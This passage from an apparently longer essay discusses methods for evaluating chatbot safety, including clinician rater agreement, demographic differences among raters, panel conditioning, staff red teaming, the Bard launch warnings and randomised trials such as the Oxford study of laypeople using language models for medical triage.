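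The company then tried again with more preparation. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, trained six clinicians and gave them a form with 30 specific items. Three clinicians rated each of 90 new simulated conversations without knowing which chatbot had produced it. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is

1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

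An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance. The clinicians reached 0.77, above the common minimum of 0.70. All three gave the same rating in about 75% of cases. Pairs of clinicians disagreed about 17% of the time, down from 57% by the same measure in the first study.

This is a large improvement, but the remaining disagreements were often serious. The most common, 27.5% of the total, was between "best practice" and "high potential for harm". All six clinicians worked for Spring Health, so they may have shared habits that outside clinicians lack.

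Jafari and colleagues found much less agreement. Their three psychiatrists used eight five-point scales to rate 360 replies to invented messages about mental health. The intraclass correlation, the share of variation in scores that comes from real differences between the replies, ranged from 0.09 to 0.30. Values below 0.40 usually count as poor. Replies about suicide and self-harm were among the most disputed.

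Interviews showed that the psychiatrists had different ideas of a good reply. On the scale for boundaries and disclaimers, one psychiatrist gave high marks only if the chatbot explicitly reminded the user that it was an AI and not a professional, and gave 92% of the replies a 2. Another thought it was enough for the chatbot to suggest professional help and not claim to be therapy. The stricter psychiatrist gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that the other gave a 4, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which matches neither opinion.

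A routine quality check could easily flag the stricter psychiatrist as a careless rater. Aroyo and colleagues removed 19 of their 123 raters, some for working suspiciously fast and some for giving every conversation the same label. Such checks are necessary with paid raters, but a short interview before removing someone would help distinguish carelessness from a strict standard.

The low correlations exaggerate the disagreement somewhat. If most replies deserve similar scores, the correlation is low even when raters give nearly the same scores. The psychiatrists' scores were typically about half a point from their average. However, similarity among the replies can't explain the gap on boundaries, where the most lenient psychiatrist averaged 1.7 points more than the strictest.

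The rubric probably explains much of why the Spring Health clinicians agreed so much better. They had specific items to check and got feedback after every 30 conversations, whereas Jafari and colleagues deliberately chose psychiatrists with different approaches and asked for broad judgements. *VERA-MH* (2026) credits narrower questions and a set flow between them with helping AI judges agree with clinicians. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), human raters also reached substantial agreement on replies to users with symptoms of psychosis, using criteria that the researchers had developed with psychologists and psychiatrists.

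High agreement among trained panel members mainly shows that they can apply the same rules. This makes results easier to reproduce, but if the rules omit a danger, all the members are likely to miss it.

### Differences by age, sex, ethnicity and country

Larger studies show that some disagreement is related to raters' demographics. *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* (2023) covers 1,340 conversations and about 250 raters from the DICES project. Younger raters were more likely to call a conversation unsafe, and the odds fell by about 35% with each older age group. Ethnicity had little clear effect alone, but it mattered in combination with sex. Compared with White men, East Asian women had about half the odds of calling a conversation unsafe, while South Asian women had higher odds. Indigenous raters reacted most strongly to severity. Their estimated chance of calling a conversation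 unsafe rose from 20% for benign conversations to 53% for extreme ones, but this estimate is weak because only ten raters were Indigenous.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, collected 27,375 ratings from 1,095 people in the US and Germany. Men rated replies 18% less toxic than women did, and Black participants rated them 44% higher on emotional awareness than White participants did. Age had no clear effect on toxicity ratings. This differs from the DICES result, possibly because the study used only gender-related prompts and replies from a model without safety filtering. Developers should be wary of assuming that a group that was strict in one study will be strict about a different product.

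A rater's country matters too. For *Quantifying the Salience of Geo-Cultural Values for Pluralistic Safety Alignment*, Saakyan, Rastogi and Aroyo (2026) searched 1,062 records and found only eight datasets with both demographic and geographic information about raters. They grouped countries into cultural zones with similar values. In six datasets, a rater's zone helped to predict safety ratings even after they accounted for demographics such as age and sex. They estimate that about 10% of the items would wrongly pass as safe without raters from the right cultures.

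These effects are real but small compared with differences between individuals. Saakyan and colleagues found that, on average, demographics accounted for only about 5% of the variation between raters, and cultural zone for about 5%. Two people of the same age, sex and ethnicity may therefore disagree almost as much as two people picked at random. One older woman on a panel can't represent older women in general, so a developer who wants to know what a group thinks needs many people from it.

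### What averaging hides

Suppose a panel of 30 people, six of them over 75, rates the reply about the ceiling light from 1 (harmless) to 5 (dangerous). The six older members give it a 5 and the other 24 give it a 1. The average is 1.8, and the reply is safe by majority vote. If the product is for older people, both summaries are badly misleading.

When only a minority of people see a harm, adding raters makes a majority vote less likely to report it. If one person in five sees the harm, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will report it about 6% of the time, and a majority of 100 almost never will. The larger panel is much more likely to include people who see the harm, but the other raters will almost always outvote them.

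*Decoding Safety Feedback from Diverse Raters* (2025) reports ratings of an AI-generated image of a person with schizophrenia. Young South Asian men rated it mostly not harmful, while young Black men rated it completely harmful. An average across all raters would have hidden this split, though the split may partly reflect the individuals involved, since groups this narrow contain few raters per image.

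Reporting by group keeps such splits visible. For the ceiling light, the developer would publish averages of 5 for members over 75 and 1 for everyone else, with the number of people in each group. Worst-case reporting scores the reply by the average from the most concerned group, which here is 5. A gate could require every group's average to stay below a limit.

Failing every reply that a minority flags causes false alarms. Suppose each member wrongly flags 5% of harmless replies, independently of the others. If one flag from any of the 30 members counts as a failure, 79% of harmless replies will fail. If the developer divides the panel into ten groups of three and requires two flags from the same group, 7% will fail. It seems sensible to have somebody with relevant knowledge read a conversation that a minority flags, rather than fail it automatically. The stop-smoking chatbot's gate treated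 severe safety errors in much the same way.

Averaging ratings can also weaken a system trained on them. When Ali and colleagues trained models on every individual rating, toxicity fell about 53% more than when they trained on majority votes.

### Panel conditioning

Panel members who test several versions of a chatbot change as they learn. They may discover that it confuses dates and stop asking about them, so they record fewer failures even though the chatbot has not improved. They may also become stricter as they get better at spotting errors, or more lenient as they get used to them.

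Survey researchers have dealt with this problem for decades because official statistics depend on repeated interviews. The US Current Population Survey, the source of the official unemployment rate, interviews each household for four months, pauses for eight, then interviews it for four more. Households in their first month tend to report more unemployment than those that have answered before. One possible explanation is that some people learn that certain answers lead to more questions. Another is that the people who keep answering differ from those who drop out.

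There is little evidence about panels that judge chatbots. Bentley and colleagues checked agreement as their study went on and found an alpha of 0.81 after the first 30 conversations, 0.78 after 60 and 0.77 after all 90. The decline is well within the margin of error, and the clinicians got feedback along the way. But measuring agreement can't detect a shift that everyone shares, because alpha could have stayed the same if all six clinicians had become more lenient together.

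Data from the DICES project hint that the overall level of ratings can change over time. Raters judged the same 990 conversations in two phases, and *Intersectionality in Conversational AI Safety* reports about 15% lower odds of an unsafe rating in the second phase. Conditioning is one possible cause, but a change in raters or working conditions could have had the same effect.

A developer can limit conditioning by rotating the members, for example by replacing six of the 30 before each new version, so that nobody stays for more than five rounds. The developer then has to recruit and train six people each time, and only 24 members can compare the new version with the previous one. In the earlier example of ratings on a seven-point scale, having fewer members to compare the versions would raise the standard error of the comparison only slightly, from 0.155 to about 0.17 points.

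The developer can also mix the same 20 old transcripts into every round, without telling members which they are. The transcripts never change, so if their average score rises by 0.3 points, the members have become more lenient by about that much. These anchor conversations take up rating time, and members may start to recognise them. The anchor conversations also can't show whether members have learned to avoid the system's weak points, because members rate them without typing anything new.

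A fresh comparison group can detect both kinds of change. New people try the current version with the same instructions, and the developer compares their ratings and the number of failures they find with the panel's. The group can also serve as the second panel that checks for over-fitting. Using one is the most expensive of these measures because it requires recruiting new people, and it isn't very sensitive. With 30 people in each group, a difference in average rating of less than about 0.6 points on the seven-point scale could easily be due to chance.

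A difference between the groups also doesn't prove that the newcomers' ratings are more accurate. A fresh group may better reflect users' first day with a chatbot, but regular users learn how it tends to respond, just as the panel does, so an experienced panel may better reflect their tenth week.

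## Tests by developers and other staff

A panel member can report that a chatbot gave a wrong answer but usually can't find out why. Staff can often find the cause because they have access to the system and its logs (stored records of each conversation). Suppose a panel member tells a bank that its chatbot quoted the wrong overdraft fee. An engineer can look up the conversation, see which documents the chatbot retrieved, and send the same message again. If the chatbot answers correctly when the engineer supplies the right page of the price list by hand, the fault is probably in the document search rather than the language model.

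Intermittent faults take more work. If the wrong fee appears in one reply out of 20, ten reruns after a repair have a 60% chance of all being correct even if the repair did nothing. It takes about 60 correct reruns, which staff can automate, to support a claim that the error rate for that message is below 5%.

Logs were useful in *Empathic Prompting*, where the chatbot received the user's typed message and emotion-recognition software's reading of their face. One tester wrote of being moved by something while the software registered anger. The server had stored the message, the reading and the reply together, so the team could see that the two inputs conflicted and that the chatbot had responded to "underlying emotional tension" without treating the tester as hostile. The team suspects that the software misread a frown of empathy. This is a guess, since they did not measure the software's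 accuracy, but a questionnaire would not have given them enough information to make it.

Staff also know how the system is built, so they can attack the parts most likely to fail. They can report a weakness privately, which gives the developer time to repair it before anyone outside hears of it. The drawback is that nobody outside will know if the developer does nothing.

### How staff differ from users

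Staff know what a system can do and phrase their requests to suit it, often without noticing. This may partly explain why CSELT's employees completed more dialogues about train times than newcomers did. Colleagues also tend to have similar educations and jobs, so a staff test may include nobody who writes in a particular dialect or misunderstands a banking term. An employee whose manager has promised a launch date may hesitate to call the product unsafe.

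Most staff testers don't need the answers to the questions they ask. Someone who invents a question about overdraft fees has no bill to check the reply against and may accept a wrong answer that reads well. Using the system for daily work helps, but a software company's daily work is a poor sample of what the public will ask.

All of these biases make a system look better than it is. Expertise can have the opposite effect. The Google safety experts, for example, called far more of the DICES conversations unsafe than ordinary raters did. A developer therefore can't correct a staff result just by lowering it.

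### The Alexa Prize

Amazon's Alexa Prize offers some evidence on how employees' judgements compare with the public's. In this contest, university teams built "socialbots", programs that chatted about subjects such as sport and films through the voice assistant Alexa. They were much simpler than current chatbots, and many relied on prewritten replies. In the first contest, the bots had to pass Amazon's certification and then talk to its employees before they reached the public in May 2017 (Ram, Prasad and colleagues, *Conversational AI*, 2018). Later contests kept this order. In the third, employees got access on 28 October 2019 and all US Alexa customers on 2 December (Gabriel, Liu and colleagues, *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Third Alexa Prize*).

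By the fifth contest, if not earlier, Amazon's *SocialBot Grand Challenge Rules* allowed the company to keep a bot in the employee phase until it met certain criteria. These could include a minimum average rating, reliable operation and an ability to filter offensive content. Johnston, Flagg and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing Open Domain Dialog*, report that certification covered sensitive and inappropriate topics and that ratings helped to decide which bots moved on. All nine bots eventually reached the semifinals, so the criteria eliminated none of them, though they may have delayed some.

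Amazon's papers on the third, fourth and fifth contests give ratings only for the public phases, so they don't show how well employee ratings predicted public ones. Employee ratings would also have been hard to interpret, because the teams kept changing their bots. Amazon had a good way to compare one contest with the next. It sent a small share of users to the previous winner, with only its data refreshed. If it had similarly offered an unchanged bot to employees and then to the public, the difference in ratings would have shown how the two groups differed.

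The closest thing to a comparison comes from the first contest, in which more than 1,000 employees volunteered as judges to help choose a finalist. Amazon assigned them to the 15 unnamed bots at random, as it did with the public. Ram and colleagues found a correlation of 0.93 between the two groups' rankings, so a typical bot's two positions differed by only one or two places. However, the judges' average rating was 20% lower than the public's.

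The high correlation is encouraging for developers who want staff to choose between versions, but the lower ratings are a problem when a bot must reach a fixed threshold to pass. If the threshold were an average of 3 out of 5 and employees rated everything 20% lower than the public, a bot that the public would rate 3.5 would get 2.8 from employees and fail.

The judges may have been stricter because of what they were asked to rate, rather than because they were employees. They rated how coherent and engaging the conversation was, while the public rated how they felt about speaking with the bot again. For *On Evaluating and Comparing Open Domain Dialog Systems*, Venkatesh, Khatri and colleagues (2018) recruited over 2,000 Alexa users to rate their conversations for engagement. These users gave an average rating of 2.4, against 3 for all users, also 20% lower. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest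 that people give lower ratings when they are explicitly judging how interesting a bot is. The judges also had less reason for loyalty than most staff testers, since students had built the bots.

People who agree about a bot's average quality may still disagree about a particular conversation. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Further Advances in Open Domain Dialog Systems in the Fourth Alexa Prize*, had outside raters score 930 conversations that users had already rated. The correlation between the two sets of ratings was only 0.207. Users gave the top score to 311 conversations and the raters gave it to 27. *Towards Unified Dialogue System Evaluation* (2020) also found low agreement when an experienced dialogue researcher rated 100 of the contest's conversations. Individual tastes and moods largely cancel out in an average over thousands of conversations, but a serious failure happens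 in one conversation, and an outside reviewer may judge it very differently from the user.

Some offensive replies did reach the public. In the first contest, Amazon monitored the bots' replies and took a bot offline for at least six hours if it said something profane or offensive. Ram and colleagues describe such incidents as infrequent but give no number. The teams were still revising their bots after release and may have introduced new faults, so the incidents were not necessarily all due to gaps in certification or the employee phase.

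### A first test among colleagues

*Empathic Prompting* used far fewer testers and kept its first test in-house for ethical reasons. Five colleagues, aged 25 to 63, looked at images meant to stir emotions, talked with the chatbot about them for five minutes and filled in questionnaires. They found the chatbot friendly and intelligent, but their scores for perceived safety, based on whether they felt relaxed, calm and serene, were lower and more varied.

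The low scores are hard to interpret. The images may have made people uneasy regardless of what the chatbot did, and the study did not test a version without the face readings for comparison. Answers to the three safety questions were also inconsistent. Their Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency that is 1 when all questions agree perfectly, was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from below zero to 0.94. The lack of a comparison also weakens the paper's suggestion that face readings make a chatbot seem more empathetic.

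Still, the colleagues raised a question that the team's automatic test did not cover. A language model had given the chatbot's underlying model a perfect safety score over 21 exchanges, but it had checked only whether the chatbot gave a fixed crisis message to users in acute distress and withheld it from everyone else, not whether the chatbot left people anxious.

A test of this kind can show that the parts of a system work together, and it can reveal common faults. The team found that the chatbot repeated itself and sometimes invented details about physical activity. Such a test gives little information about the failure rate. If none of five people encounters a serious failure, the 95% upper bound on the share of users who would encounter one is 45%, even if the five resemble the eventual users. The team calls the results formative and says they do not generalise. It plans a trial with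 outsiders once an ethics committee approves.

Starting with colleagues seems right for a chatbot that asks people about their feelings, but colleagues can be harder to refuse than strangers. Although the team says participation was voluntary, a junior researcher might not have felt entirely free to decline.

### Staff red teaming

The tests described so far mostly involve cooperative users. Red teamers might instead try to get the bank's chatbot to disclose another customer's data. They agree beforehand on what counts as success, then record their attempts, the distinct weaknesses they find and how serious each one is. Recording how much time and expertise each weakness took to find is also useful.

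Suppose ten employees attack a system 400 times and succeed 12 times. That 3% success rate doesn't measure how often the system fails in ordinary use, because the employees chose messages they expected to cause trouble. The rate also depends on how often they repeat an attack. If one of them repeats a successful attack another 100 times and it works every time, the rate rises to 22%, although the system hasn't changed. The 3% doesn't predict how often hostile users will succeed either, since they can copy whatever works and try nothing else. The number of distinct weaknesses is more informative. If all 12 successes exploited the same weakness, the team has found one fault to repair.

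If staff find no weakness, the strength of that evidence depends on how hard they looked. Suppose a weakness takes a skilled tester 40 hours to find on average, and the chance of finding it is the same in every hour. The probability of missing it after t hours is then e^(−t/40), which is 78% after 10 hours and 0.7% after 200. If finding it requires knowledge that nobody on the team has, more time won't help. The public also has far more time than the staff. A thousand hostile users who spend one hour each spend as many hours in total as one employee works in about six months.

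Two teams that work separately can roughly estimate how many weaknesses remain. Suppose the first team finds eight weaknesses and the second finds six, including four that the first team also found. The second team has then found half of what the first team found. If it has also found half of all the weaknesses, there are 12 in total, of which the teams have found ten and two remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations. The estimate will be too low if some weaknesses are easier to find than others and both teams find the easy ones, as colleagues with similar training probably will.

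### The warnings about Bard

Even thorough tests by staff protect users only if the findings can delay or stop a release. Google opened its chatbot Bard to the public in March 2023, after tests that included about 80,000 people at Google, according to Fortune (2023). One of them called Bard "a pathological liar", according to *Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023), a Bloomberg report reprinted by Insurance Journal. Another had posted an internal message in February that ended "please do not launch". Almost 7,000 people saw the message and many agreed with it, according to Windows Central's *Google reportedly ignored warnings before launching the 'worse than useless' Bard*. Employees also warned that Bard's advice on scuba diving and landing a plane could kill or seriously injure someone.

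In March, two reviewers on the team of Jen Gennai, who led Google's AI governance, also recommended blocking the release of Bard. Business Insider (2023) reports that they were concerned about false or dangerous statements. According to an article on the Communications Today site, two people familiar with the process told the New York Times that Gennai removed the recommendation and played down the risks. Gennai replied that she had corrected inaccurate assumptions and listed additional risks. She also said that because Bard was an experiment, the reviewers were not supposed to comment on whether to release it.

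The two accounts conflict on whether Gennai softened the assessment, but in both, the reviewers had no power to stop the release. Employees told Bloomberg that Google's leaders expected the public to forgive the faults of a product labelled an experiment. In December 2022, Gennai had told staff that products still had to meet the full standard for child safety, but that Google might not have time to wait for perfection in other areas.

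Google released its chatbot gradually while it was still imperfect. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, told employees that users would surprise them and that "things will go wrong". Some faults are too rare for even 80,000 testers to find, which is a reasonable argument for gradual release. The argument doesn't apply to faults that staff have already found, such as dangerous advice about diving.

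The warnings don't prove the release was a mistake, because they don't show how often Bard gave dangerous advice or whether rival chatbots did better. With 80,000 testers, some will object to almost any product, and if only 1% do, that is 800 people, so a developer can't let every objection stop a release. The developer can avoid this problem by setting the conditions for release in advance, provided that somebody outside the product team decides whether the system has met them.

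Such a gate is easier to enforce when a delay does little harm. Amazon lost almost nothing by limiting a student team's bot to its employees for another week. Google went ahead after its leaders had declared a "code red" over competition. OpenAI also went ahead in 2025, when its expert testers had doubts but the measurements looked good.

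## Controlled studies with outside users

A controlled study tests whether people are better off with a chatbot than without it, which none of the tests described so far can show. A panel member or an employee may report a wrong answer, but a search engine might have given the same person an equally wrong one. Researchers usually recruit strangers and randomly assign some to use the chatbot and others to a comparison group that does without it. If people chose for themselves, the most worried might pick the chatbot, and their results would partly reflect the worry. Random assignment spreads worried people, and every other kind of person, roughly evenly across the groups, so a difference in results that is too large to be explained by chance is probably due to the chatbot.

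The researchers also measure outcomes in people, such as whether someone with stroke symptoms decides to call an ambulance. An accurate reply may still lead to a bad outcome if the user misreads it or doesn't believe it.

### The Oxford study

In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) recruited 1,298 British adults through Prolific, a company that supplies paid research participants. Each participant read a description of an illness, written as though it were their own, and said which health service they needed and which medical conditions had led them to that choice.

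Three doctors drafted ten scenarios and revised them until they agreed on the best course of action, choosing from five options that ran from self-care to an ambulance. The illnesses ranged from a common cold to a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, then listed the conditions relevant to each scenario. The descriptions also contained details unrelated to the illness, so participants had to work out what mattered.

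Three of the four groups used a language model through the same chat window without knowing which model. The models were OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 and Cohere's Command R+, which searches the internet before it answers. The comparison group could use whatever they would normally use at home, which was mostly a search engine or the National Health Service website. Each group supplied 600 answers, with at most two from any one person.

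Bean and colleagues also gave the models the full text of each scenario, with no user involved. The table compares how often each model named a relevant condition in that test and in conversation with participants. The last column shows how often the model alone chose the best course of action.

| Model | Relevant condition, model alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Best course of action, model alone |
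| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse than the models alone. In their final answers, they named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the best course of action in fewer than 44.2%. The comparison group chose the best course of action about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high. If the chatbot users named one a third of the time, the comparison group would have done so about 47% of the time. All four groups tended to underestimate how urgent the illness was, which is usually more dangerous than overestimating it.

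For courses of action, the study could have missed a modest benefit or harm from using a chatbot. With 600 answers in each group, the margin of error on a difference between two groups is nearly six percentage points either way.

The result for conditions is firmer. The statistical tests appear to treat all answers as independent, although most participants gave two. Even if each person's two answers were perfectly correlated, the design effect would be only 2, so the 95% confidence interval for the odds ratio would widen from 1.45–2.13 to about 1.34–2.31, which still favours the comparison group. A bigger uncertainty is whether results from ten scenarios about common illnesses apply to other illnesses.

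### Where the conversations broke down

The models alone named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. In conversation with participants, they mentioned one in about 69% of cases, and participants included one in their final answers in less than 35%. Information was therefore lost both when participants described the case to the model and when they used its replies.

To see how, Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely. In 16 of them, the participant's first message left out information the model needed. Seven of those participants mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes in reply to a question from the model, and the other nine never did.

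Participants also had trouble choosing among the models' suggestions. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were right. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions, and 38.7% of these were right. That is only slightly better than picking from the models' suggestions at random, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones. One participant explained their choice by saying that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

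The models also made mistakes of their own. One recommended an incomplete American phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two participants with the haemorrhage scenario described nearly the same symptoms and got opposite advice. According to Newsmax's *Study* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report, the one who reported the "worst headache ever" was correctly told to go to hospital, while the one who reported a "terrible" headache was told to lie down in a darkened room. A tester who tried only the first wording would have missed the error.

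The participants left out details, as patients also do with doctors, but doctors know what to ask, and a chatbot could do the same. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025) covers three interview studies and one quantitative study of people with real health questions. These users valued a model that asked for missing details first, even when this delayed the answer by several turns. Such questions might reduce how much relevant information users leave out. However, people can value a conversation without making a better decision afterward, and more questions from the model would not by themselves help anyone choose between its suggestions.

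### Exams and simulated patients

A study with 1,298 people takes months, so developers would like a cheaper test that predicts the same result. Bean and colleagues tried two.

The first was a set of 236 multiple-choice questions from medical licensing exams, chosen to match the illnesses in the scenarios. Three models and ten scenarios gave 30 combinations. The model's exam score was higher than its users' success rate at naming a relevant condition in all 30, and higher than their success rate at choosing a course of action in 26. In several cases, a model scored over 80% on the exam questions while its users scored below 20%. Exam scores were also largely uncorrelated with users' results, so a developer could not have estimated those results by subtracting a fixed amount from the exam scores.

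The second test replaced the participants with GPT-4o, instructed to act as a patient without medical knowledge. These simulated patients were much more successful than real people, choosing the best course of action in 57.3% of 300 conversations and naming a relevant condition in 60.7%. They were also too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations, all ten simulated patients chose correctly or all ten chose wrongly, whereas real people given the same scenario varied.

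The simulation was not much better at predicting which scenarios would cause trouble. A perfect simulation would have a regression slope of 1, meaning that if simulated patients scored ten points higher on one scenario than on another, real people would too. For courses of action, the slopes were between 0.20 and 0.33, so a ten-point difference in the simulation corresponded to a difference of only two or three points among people. For conditions, the slopes were indistinguishable from zero.

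OpenAI's method of replaying real users' messages to a new model avoids one weakness of simulated patients, since real people wrote the messages. But it can't show what users would do with the new reply, and the Oxford participants failed to use about half of the correct suggestions they received. A better simulation may be possible, but a developer would have to check it against a study with people before relying on it.

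The University of Oxford's announcement of the results (2026) described a major gap between the promise of language models and their usefulness to people seeking medical advice. The team wants developers to test such systems on diverse real users before release, much as drug companies run clinical trials. Prolific, which sells access to such users, helped fund the study, according to Newsmax, which is a reason for some caution about the recommendation. However, Bean and colleagues registered their plan for the human experiment in advance, which limited their freedom to pick a convenient analysis afterwards.

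### Newer models

Participants took part between August and October 2024, and the study appeared in February 2026. An OpenAI spokesperson told CNA (*Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*) that the company had phased out the model studied and that its current models were significantly better at health questions. The company's internal data showed fewer invented facts and errors in potentially urgent situations.

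This is a fair objection to using the Oxford figures to describe current chatbots, but it doesn't show how well people do with newer ones. The older models already named a relevant condition 95% of the time when given the whole scenario, so more medical knowledge could add little there. Newer models would help users more if they asked better questions and gave one clear recommendation, but only another study with people can establish whether they do.

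*ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* examines a newer product, which OpenAI launched in January 2026. The researchers gave it 60 written cases under 16 different conditions, for 960 replies. It recognised classic emergencies such as stroke, but in 52% of emergencies it recommended less urgent care than doctors considered necessary. For diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous complication of diabetes, for example, it advised seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours. In borderline cases, its advice was much more likely to change, usually towards less urgent care, if the case included family or friends playing down the symptoms.

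These are worrying errors, but no people took part, so the test is closer to the first part of the Oxford study than to the second. Some users would go to hospital regardless of the chatbot's advice, and others would get worse advice because they described their symptoms less clearly than in the written cases.

The registry entry for *The Diagnostic and Triage Capacity of Laypeople-large Language Model Collaboration in China* describes a much larger trial, with 6,360 participants between April and July 2025. Researchers randomly assigned them to use either the Chinese model DeepSeek or a search engine, according to a copy of the entry on the trials site of the software company Veeva. Participants first made a guess without help, so the researchers can measure how much each person improved as well as how the groups differed. This makes the comparison more precise, for the same reason that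 a fixed panel is good for comparing two versions. The trial was complete when the entry was last updated in November 2025. The Oxford team plans similar studies in other countries and languages, and over time.

### Harm that takes weeks to appear

Each participant in the Oxford study answered only two scenarios, and some harms develop too slowly for such a short study to detect. Schwartz, Westling and colleagues (2027) argue in *CIRCLE*, for example, that "AI psychosis" and other psychological effects of relying too heavily on chatbots build up over many conversations rather than resulting from any single reply.

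The best-known trial of slower effects is *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of MIT and OpenAI. In it, 981 people used ChatGPT for four weeks and exchanged more than 300,000 messages with it, or about 11 per person per day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to a text version, a neutral voice or a more engaging voice. They also randomly assigned people to talk about personal subjects, impersonal subjects or anything they liked, which made nine groups of about 109 people. They measured loneliness, contact with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

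The voice versions at first seemed to leave people less lonely and less dependent on the chatbot than text did, but this advantage shrank among heavy users. People who discussed personal subjects ended up slightly lonelier than those who talked about anything they liked, though they tended to be less dependent. In every group, people who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier, more dependent on it and socialised less.

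The last finding is the most alarming, but it rests on weaker evidence than the others. The researchers assigned the voice and the subject, but participants decided how long to talk beyond the minimum, so it may simply be that lonely people talk to a chatbot more. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so it can't show whether four weeks with ChatGPT made people lonelier than four weeks without it. To test whether heavy use causes loneliness, researchers could limit a randomly chosen half of the participants to ten minutes a day and leave the others unrestricted.

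Longer studies also tend to lose more people, partly because they ask more of them. For *More than Decision Support* (2026), researchers asked patients who used chatbots for their own health problems to supply transcripts of their conversations and report how the chatbot had affected their mood that day and what their doctors had said. If 100 people join a study like this and 15 drop out, up to 15% of those who joined could have been harmed even if none of the remaining 85 were, because nobody knows what happened to the people who left.

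Drop-out biases results most when it differs between groups. If a chatbot upsets some people and they leave, the results from those who stay will make it look safer than it is. In the Oxford study, 101 people (about 7%) left after being assigned to a group, and the numbers were similar in all four groups. Bean and colleagues also replaced 98 participants because a technical fault had stopped GPT-4o or Llama 3 from replying. This was reasonable in a study of the models' answers, but a study of the whole service would have to count those cases, because a sick person who gets no reply still needs help.

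### Trials under supervision

Researchers can include people who are already ill if staff monitor them closely enough. Heinz, Mackin and colleagues (2025) did this in *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment*, which tested Dartmouth College's therapy chatbot, Therabot, with 210 people who had depression or anxiety or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The researchers randomly assigned 106 participants to use Therabot for four weeks and the other 104 to a waiting list.

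Symptoms fell by an average of 51% among Therabot users with depression, 31% among those with anxiety and 19% among those at risk of an eating disorder. All three groups improved more than their counterparts on the waiting list. These are large effects, but a waiting list is a weak comparison. People on it know they are getting no attention, so the trial doesn't show how much of the improvement came from Therabot's replies and how much from having something to turn to.

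Staff reviewed Therabot's messages after it sent them. They contacted participants 15 times over safety concerns, such as suicidal thoughts, and 13 times to correct an inappropriate response from Therabot. The good results therefore reflect both the chatbot and the staff's supervision.

Supervision can make a chatbot look much safer in a trial than it would be without supervisors. If a chatbot fails seriously in a share p of conversations, and supervisors catch a share q of the failures before they do harm, users come to harm in at most p(1 − q) of conversations. Suppose a supervised trial finds harm in one conversation in 1,000, and the supervisors caught 90% of the failures. Without them, up to one conversation in 100 could end in harm. A developer can only make this correction if the supervisors record everything they caught, so that record, with the reasons for each intervention, is among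 the most useful results of a supervised trial.

In the AMIE study at the Boston clinic, no doctor had to stop a conversation, but *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (Live Well News, 2026) reports that doctors corrected or added to as many as six of the chats. None of the patients needed emergency care, and Brodeur and colleagues acknowledge that AMIE's handling of real emergencies remains unstudied. They still conclude that conversational AI can be safe for patients with most urgent-care complaints. That seems reasonable when a doctor is present, but the study provides much less support for letting patients use AMIE alone.

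Supervision can also change how users behave. Someone who knows that a doctor is reading along may describe symptoms more carefully, or worry less about a doubtful reply because they expect the doctor to object if it is wrong. At home, they would have to judge the reply alone. The system may also change after its trial, as happened with the eating-disorder chatbot Tessa.

### The case for large standing groups

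Each of these studies recruited its own participants and used its own measures, which makes the results hard to compare. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) argues for permanent facilities where hundreds or thousands of people would try AI systems over days or weeks. Researchers would assign conditions at random, hide which system each participant was using, and combine surveys with conversation records. Like NIST, *Reality Check* calls this field testing, although participants would work through scenarios in a simulated environment. The paper said that no infrastructure or community yet existed for this work.

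*CIRCLE* sets out six steps for such a test and illustrates them with an invented school. Teachers and parents first say what worries them, for instance that teachers will defer to a chatbot. The evaluators turn such worries into things they can count, such as how often a teacher checks a quiz the chatbot wrote. They run the trial, analyse it, explain the results to the school and keep monitoring after the chatbot is in use. The evaluators would also recruit people who don't use AI, because studies of willing users overlook them.

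Participants would give informed consent, receive training, and get a code of conduct that describes the system's known faults and explains how to report harm. These protections are sensible, but they make participants less like the public. Someone who has just read a list of a chatbot's faults will probably catch more of its mistakes than someone who has just downloaded it. If the tasks were harmless, a trial could measure this effect by giving the full list to a random half of the participants and only a basic warning to the rest.

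*Real-World AI Evaluation* (Schwartz and Waters, 2026) describes the Forum for Real-World AI Measurement and Evaluation (FRAME), an organisation based at Virginia State University that is meant to put the idea into practice. FRAME plans to keep groups of thousands of remote participants, including specialised groups such as nurses or civil servants, and to run automated conversations on the same scenarios. It would record when people relied on a system, corrected it, worked around it or gave up. It would also look for early warnings of harm, such as binge-like use, and repeat the studies in waves to follow slower changes.

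The Oxford study is good evidence for the central idea. Bean and colleagues gave the same ten scenarios to people, to models alone and to simulated patients, and learned most from the differences between the results. FRAME would do this for more products and over longer periods. So far, *Reality Check*, *CIRCLE* and *Real-World AI Evaluation* contain proposals but no trial results. Schwartz is the first author of all three, so they amount to one proposal at three stages of development. Schwartz and Waters also deliberately postpone giving exact formulas for their measures.

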